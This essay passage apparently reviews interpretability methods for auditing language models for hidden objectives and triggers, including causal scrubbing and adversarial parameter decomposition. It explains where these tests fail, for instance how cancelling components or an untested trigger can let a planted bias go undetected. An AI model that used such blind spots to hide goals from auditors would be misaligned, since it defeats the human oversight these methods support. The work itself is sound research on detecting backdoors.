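Suppose an auditor suspects that a model secretly favours a certain company, but the model is impartial. The auditor writes pairs of requests for product advice that differ only in the company's name. The auditor then trains a direction so that copying the model's activation along it from the suspected company's prompt into the other prompt makes the model recommend the product. The model has to represent the company's name and is able to recommend products, so a direction that mixes the directions for these two things could make the patch succeed. It could also work on new prompts, as the learned direction in GPT-2 did. The auditor would then report a hidden preference, although the effect came from training the direction.

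The simplest safeguard is to compare the model's unpatched answers to the two prompts. If they are the same, copying the whole layer from one prompt to the other will not change them, and the learned direction is not evidence of favouritism on these prompts. Another check would be to repeat the training on an impartial control model.

A retained subspace could mislead an auditor in a similar way. For example, if the projection sends ordinary answers through a dormant feature associated with deception, that feature will be active in the cut-down model on harmless prompts, such as syllogisms. An auditor who studied only the cut-down model might conclude that the original model reasons about deception when it answers those prompts.

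The opposite mistake is to dismiss every dormant direction as an artefact. A direction that responds to a real trigger is also dormant on prompts without the trigger, and copying the whole activation on those prompts would show no effect either. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether ordinary inputs can activate the routes they found, as edits to the activations can. An auditor who finds such a route should look for a prompt that activates it in the unmodified model before calling it a hidden objective.

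## Testing every combination of removals

Cancellation can inflate the effect of a learned direction, and it can also make an ordinary retention test misleading, because the test removes everything outside the chosen part at once. Suppose a model's logit for "valid" is 1 (a probability of 73%), and two components outside the chosen part, A and B, contribute 2 and −2 to it. Removing both leaves the logit at 1, so the test passes and both components look irrelevant. But removing only A lowers the logit to −1 (27%), and removing only B raises it to 3 (95%).

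A hidden trigger could work this way. If B stops contributing when a prompt mentions a certain company, A pushes the model towards "valid" on those prompts. On all other prompts the two cancel, so a cut-down model without them matches the original on those other prompts but lacks the bias. Removing components one at a time would expose the pair, but would miss redundant copies. A test that detects both cancelling pairs and redundant copies has to try combinations, and $n$ components have $2^n$ of them.

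### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter test for explanations of how a model works. The researcher first matches parts of the model to the steps they supposedly compute. Suppose a model receives three numbers, and the explanation is that part P checks whether the first is greater than 3, part Q does the same for the second, part R combines the two checks, and part S is irrelevant. While the model processes (5, 6, 7), the test can take P's activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, and S's activation from a run on any input. The algorithm works back from the output, making a random permitted replacement at every step. If the explanation is right, the model's average performance should not change.

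The score is 100% if the loss doesn't change and 0% if it rises to the level produced by shuffling the labels. Redwood's explanation of a small model that checks whether brackets balance scored 72%. A simple account of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, scored 35%, and a more detailed one scored 86%. One of the method's developers later wrote that these negative results led the group to abandon interpretability research within a few months.

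A cancelling pair can still pass this test because, by default, the algorithm takes all the supposedly irrelevant inputs to a step from the same random prompt. If A's contribution varies between 2 and −2 from prompt to prompt and B's is always the opposite, their replacements cancel too. Researchers can instead draw A and B from different prompts, which would expose the pair. But *Causal scrubbing* explains in its appendix that there is no well-defined way to draw every component separately, because anyone can rewrite the same model as a different set of components.

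The test also compares averages, so gains on some inputs can hide losses on others. In an example from the appendix, a model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. A right guess scores 2 on an easy question and 10 on a hard one, a wrong guess scores −1 or −20, and "I don't know" always scores 0. The model guesses on easy questions and declines hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points if half the questions are easy and half its guesses are right. If someone claims that the model knows the answers to the hard questions, the test may replace a hard question with an easy one on which the model happened to guess right, and the average rises to about 2.6. Such a gain could offset errors elsewhere in the explanation.

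Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, explanations that got more of the order wrong scored worse, as they should. But other false explanations passed because they improved the program's performance on some inputs and reduced it on others.

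In the discussion of these results, one of Redwood's researchers suggested searching for the permitted replacements that make an explanation look worst. One of the study's authors replied that this would avoid their main counterexamples but might reveal less about how wrong an explanation is. Comparing outputs on each prompt separately, as KL divergence does, would also fix the averaging problem but would not expose the cancelling pair.

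### Splitting the weights into pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make the search for the worst removals part of how they divide up a model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece has one input direction and one output direction, as in SVD, but these need not be perpendicular to those of other pieces. There can also be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share the same dimensions. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't reproduce, and training keeps it small.

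A second network reads the model's activations and gives every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, while a piece with an importance of 0 should be removable, either fully or partly. The method then multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. An ordinary retention test covers only the case in which every $r_c$ is 0. Bushnaq and colleagues demand that the output stay the same for every choice of $r$. In other words, every set of pieces that includes the important ones must be sufficient.

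Two losses express this demand. If $W_r$ stands for the weights after this multiplication, the faithfulness loss for a particular $r$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\left(f(x\,|\,W)\,\|\,f(x\,|\,W_r)\right)\right],$$

and the minimality loss, averaged over tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_c g_c^{\,p}\right].$$

Without the minimality loss, the second network could trivially satisfy the requirement by marking every piece as important. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count of the important pieces. A further penalty on pieces that are often important encourages the method to split any piece that has two unrelated functions.

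If A and B were two such pieces, both with an importance of 0, the logit would change by $2m_A - 2m_B$. Removing all of both pieces would leave the logit unchanged. Random partial removals would shift it by about 0.67 on average, in either direction, and the worst choice would shift it by 2. The method has to mark both pieces as important, because if it marked only A, removing B would still shift the logit by 2.

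Nobody can test every choice of $r$, so training gives equal weight to random choices and to adversarial ones, which gradient ascent adjusts to make the loss as large as possible. The adversary is the main change from two methods published in 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, with the network using only a few pieces at a time. Stochastic parameter decomposition scaled better but relied on random removals. Researchers applied both mainly to toy models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could find combinations of supposedly removable pieces whose removal gave a worse loss than random removals did.

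The stricter test also rules out explanations that are just lookup tables. For each prompt, someone could build a separate piece that reproduces the model's output and mark it as important on that prompt alone. Each piece would pass an ordinary retention test without revealing anything about how the model works. The pieces would fail the stricter test because restoring the ones made for other prompts would change the output.

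### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. Of these, 9,972 were live, with an average importance above one in a million. On average, 205 of the live pieces (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each token. Keeping only those pieces raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Those pieces are therefore only roughly sufficient, even without an adversary.

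In the next test, an adversary chose the removals. It updated its choice once per step and had to use the same removals on all 128 passages in a batch.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the full model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

If the full model is certain of a word, a divergence of 0.83 nats means the altered model gives that word a probability of 44%. At 25.26 nats, the probability is about one in 90 billion. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces greatly changes the model's output, and a short search does not find those combinations.

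A search without random or adversarial removals can leave out a lot. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. When the researchers used such a search to find the fewest pieces that preserve this prediction, they needed only six, and keeping just those six raised the probability to 89.5%. Four of the pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other two detect the verb. The six pieces also predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess".

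But when an adversary chose how much of the other pieces to restore, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six pieces promote "her" without suppressing the pathways that favour other words. When the search included an adversary, the researchers needed 150 pieces, and a new adversary could still lower the probability to 44.3%. The larger account is more complete but much harder to understand, and the researchers traced only its main pathways.

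Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same flaw in much of the circuit literature, because researchers often learn which parts to keep without testing adversarial combinations of the rest. The on-off switches that Gao and colleagues trained in their sparse models fit this description.

The stricter test does not produce a unique set of pieces either. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the average similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28. On this scale, identical pieces score 1 and untrained pieces score 0.01. The researchers suggest that many equally faithful decompositions may exist, so two auditors could divide the same hidden objective into different pieces.

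### How much robustness to ask for

Requiring the output to survive every possible removal would be too strict. A network can hold more computations than it has neurons, and the ones it isn't using still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each add either 0.05 or −0.05 to a logit, in equal numbers. Their contributions cancel out, and random partial removals typically shift the logit by about 0.5. An adversary that removes all the negative ones shifts it by 25, even though the model isn't using any of them.

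This is why the adversary has to use the same removals on a whole batch of passages. The noise differs between passages, so removals that exploit it in one should not work on the others. The results in the table already include this restriction, so noise on individual passages probably doesn't explain all of the divergence at 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

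They have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough, but they suggest considering which removals people would actually make, and on which inputs. For example, a developer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the pieces that matter only in texts about biology. That set of pieces is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated prompt. If a decomposition fails only for combinations nobody would use, the failure may not matter.

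This standard is less reassuring in an audit, where an unusual prompt might switch off some pieces and leave others on, as the company's name does with B. Nobody knows which combinations real prompts can produce, so an auditor who finds a failure after 160 steps can't easily tell whether it is a danger or noise.

The adversary also needs a fixed list of pieces to choose from. Suppose an auditor tested Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace the same way, but let the adversary restore any single direction from the remainder. Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula implies that, to first order, some direction would nearly always change the output, even if the remainder as a whole had no effect, so the test would reject almost every subspace, including good ones.

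### Using the method in an audit

On prompts that an auditor tries, adversarial parameter decomposition could catch a cancelling pair that a retention test would discard. The auditor would see two strong pieces opposing each other and could look for prompts on which only one is active. Many such pairs may be harmless, like the heads in GPT-2 small that may only make the model less confident.

The method does not help find a trigger that is missing from every tested prompt. A piece contributes nothing while its input direction is inactive, so removing it has no effect and its importance can be zero. The trigger's weights must still be in the pieces or in $\Delta$, because these add up to the original matrix. An auditor could look for large pieces that are never important, but a network may also contain many weights that serve no purpose.

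A computation that is active but never affects the output would also have an importance of zero. Bushnaq and colleagues measure activity separately from importance, so an auditor could list the pieces that respond strongly to task prompts but are not important. This would search the remainder more narrowly than fitting a dictionary to everything outside a small subspace. But the list could be long, because computations that share dimensions also activate one another's pieces.

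Bushnaq and colleagues did not test a model with a hidden objective. One of their suggestions for future work is to decompose only the weight change from fine-tuning. This would suit the AuditBench models, and might show whether a planted behaviour and its concealment occupy separate pieces.

But the AuditBench models are about 1,000 times as large as the model in this study. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that assigned importance had about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analysed. Decomposing a model on a narrow set of prompts might take much less compute, but it would recover only the pieces that the model uses on those prompts.
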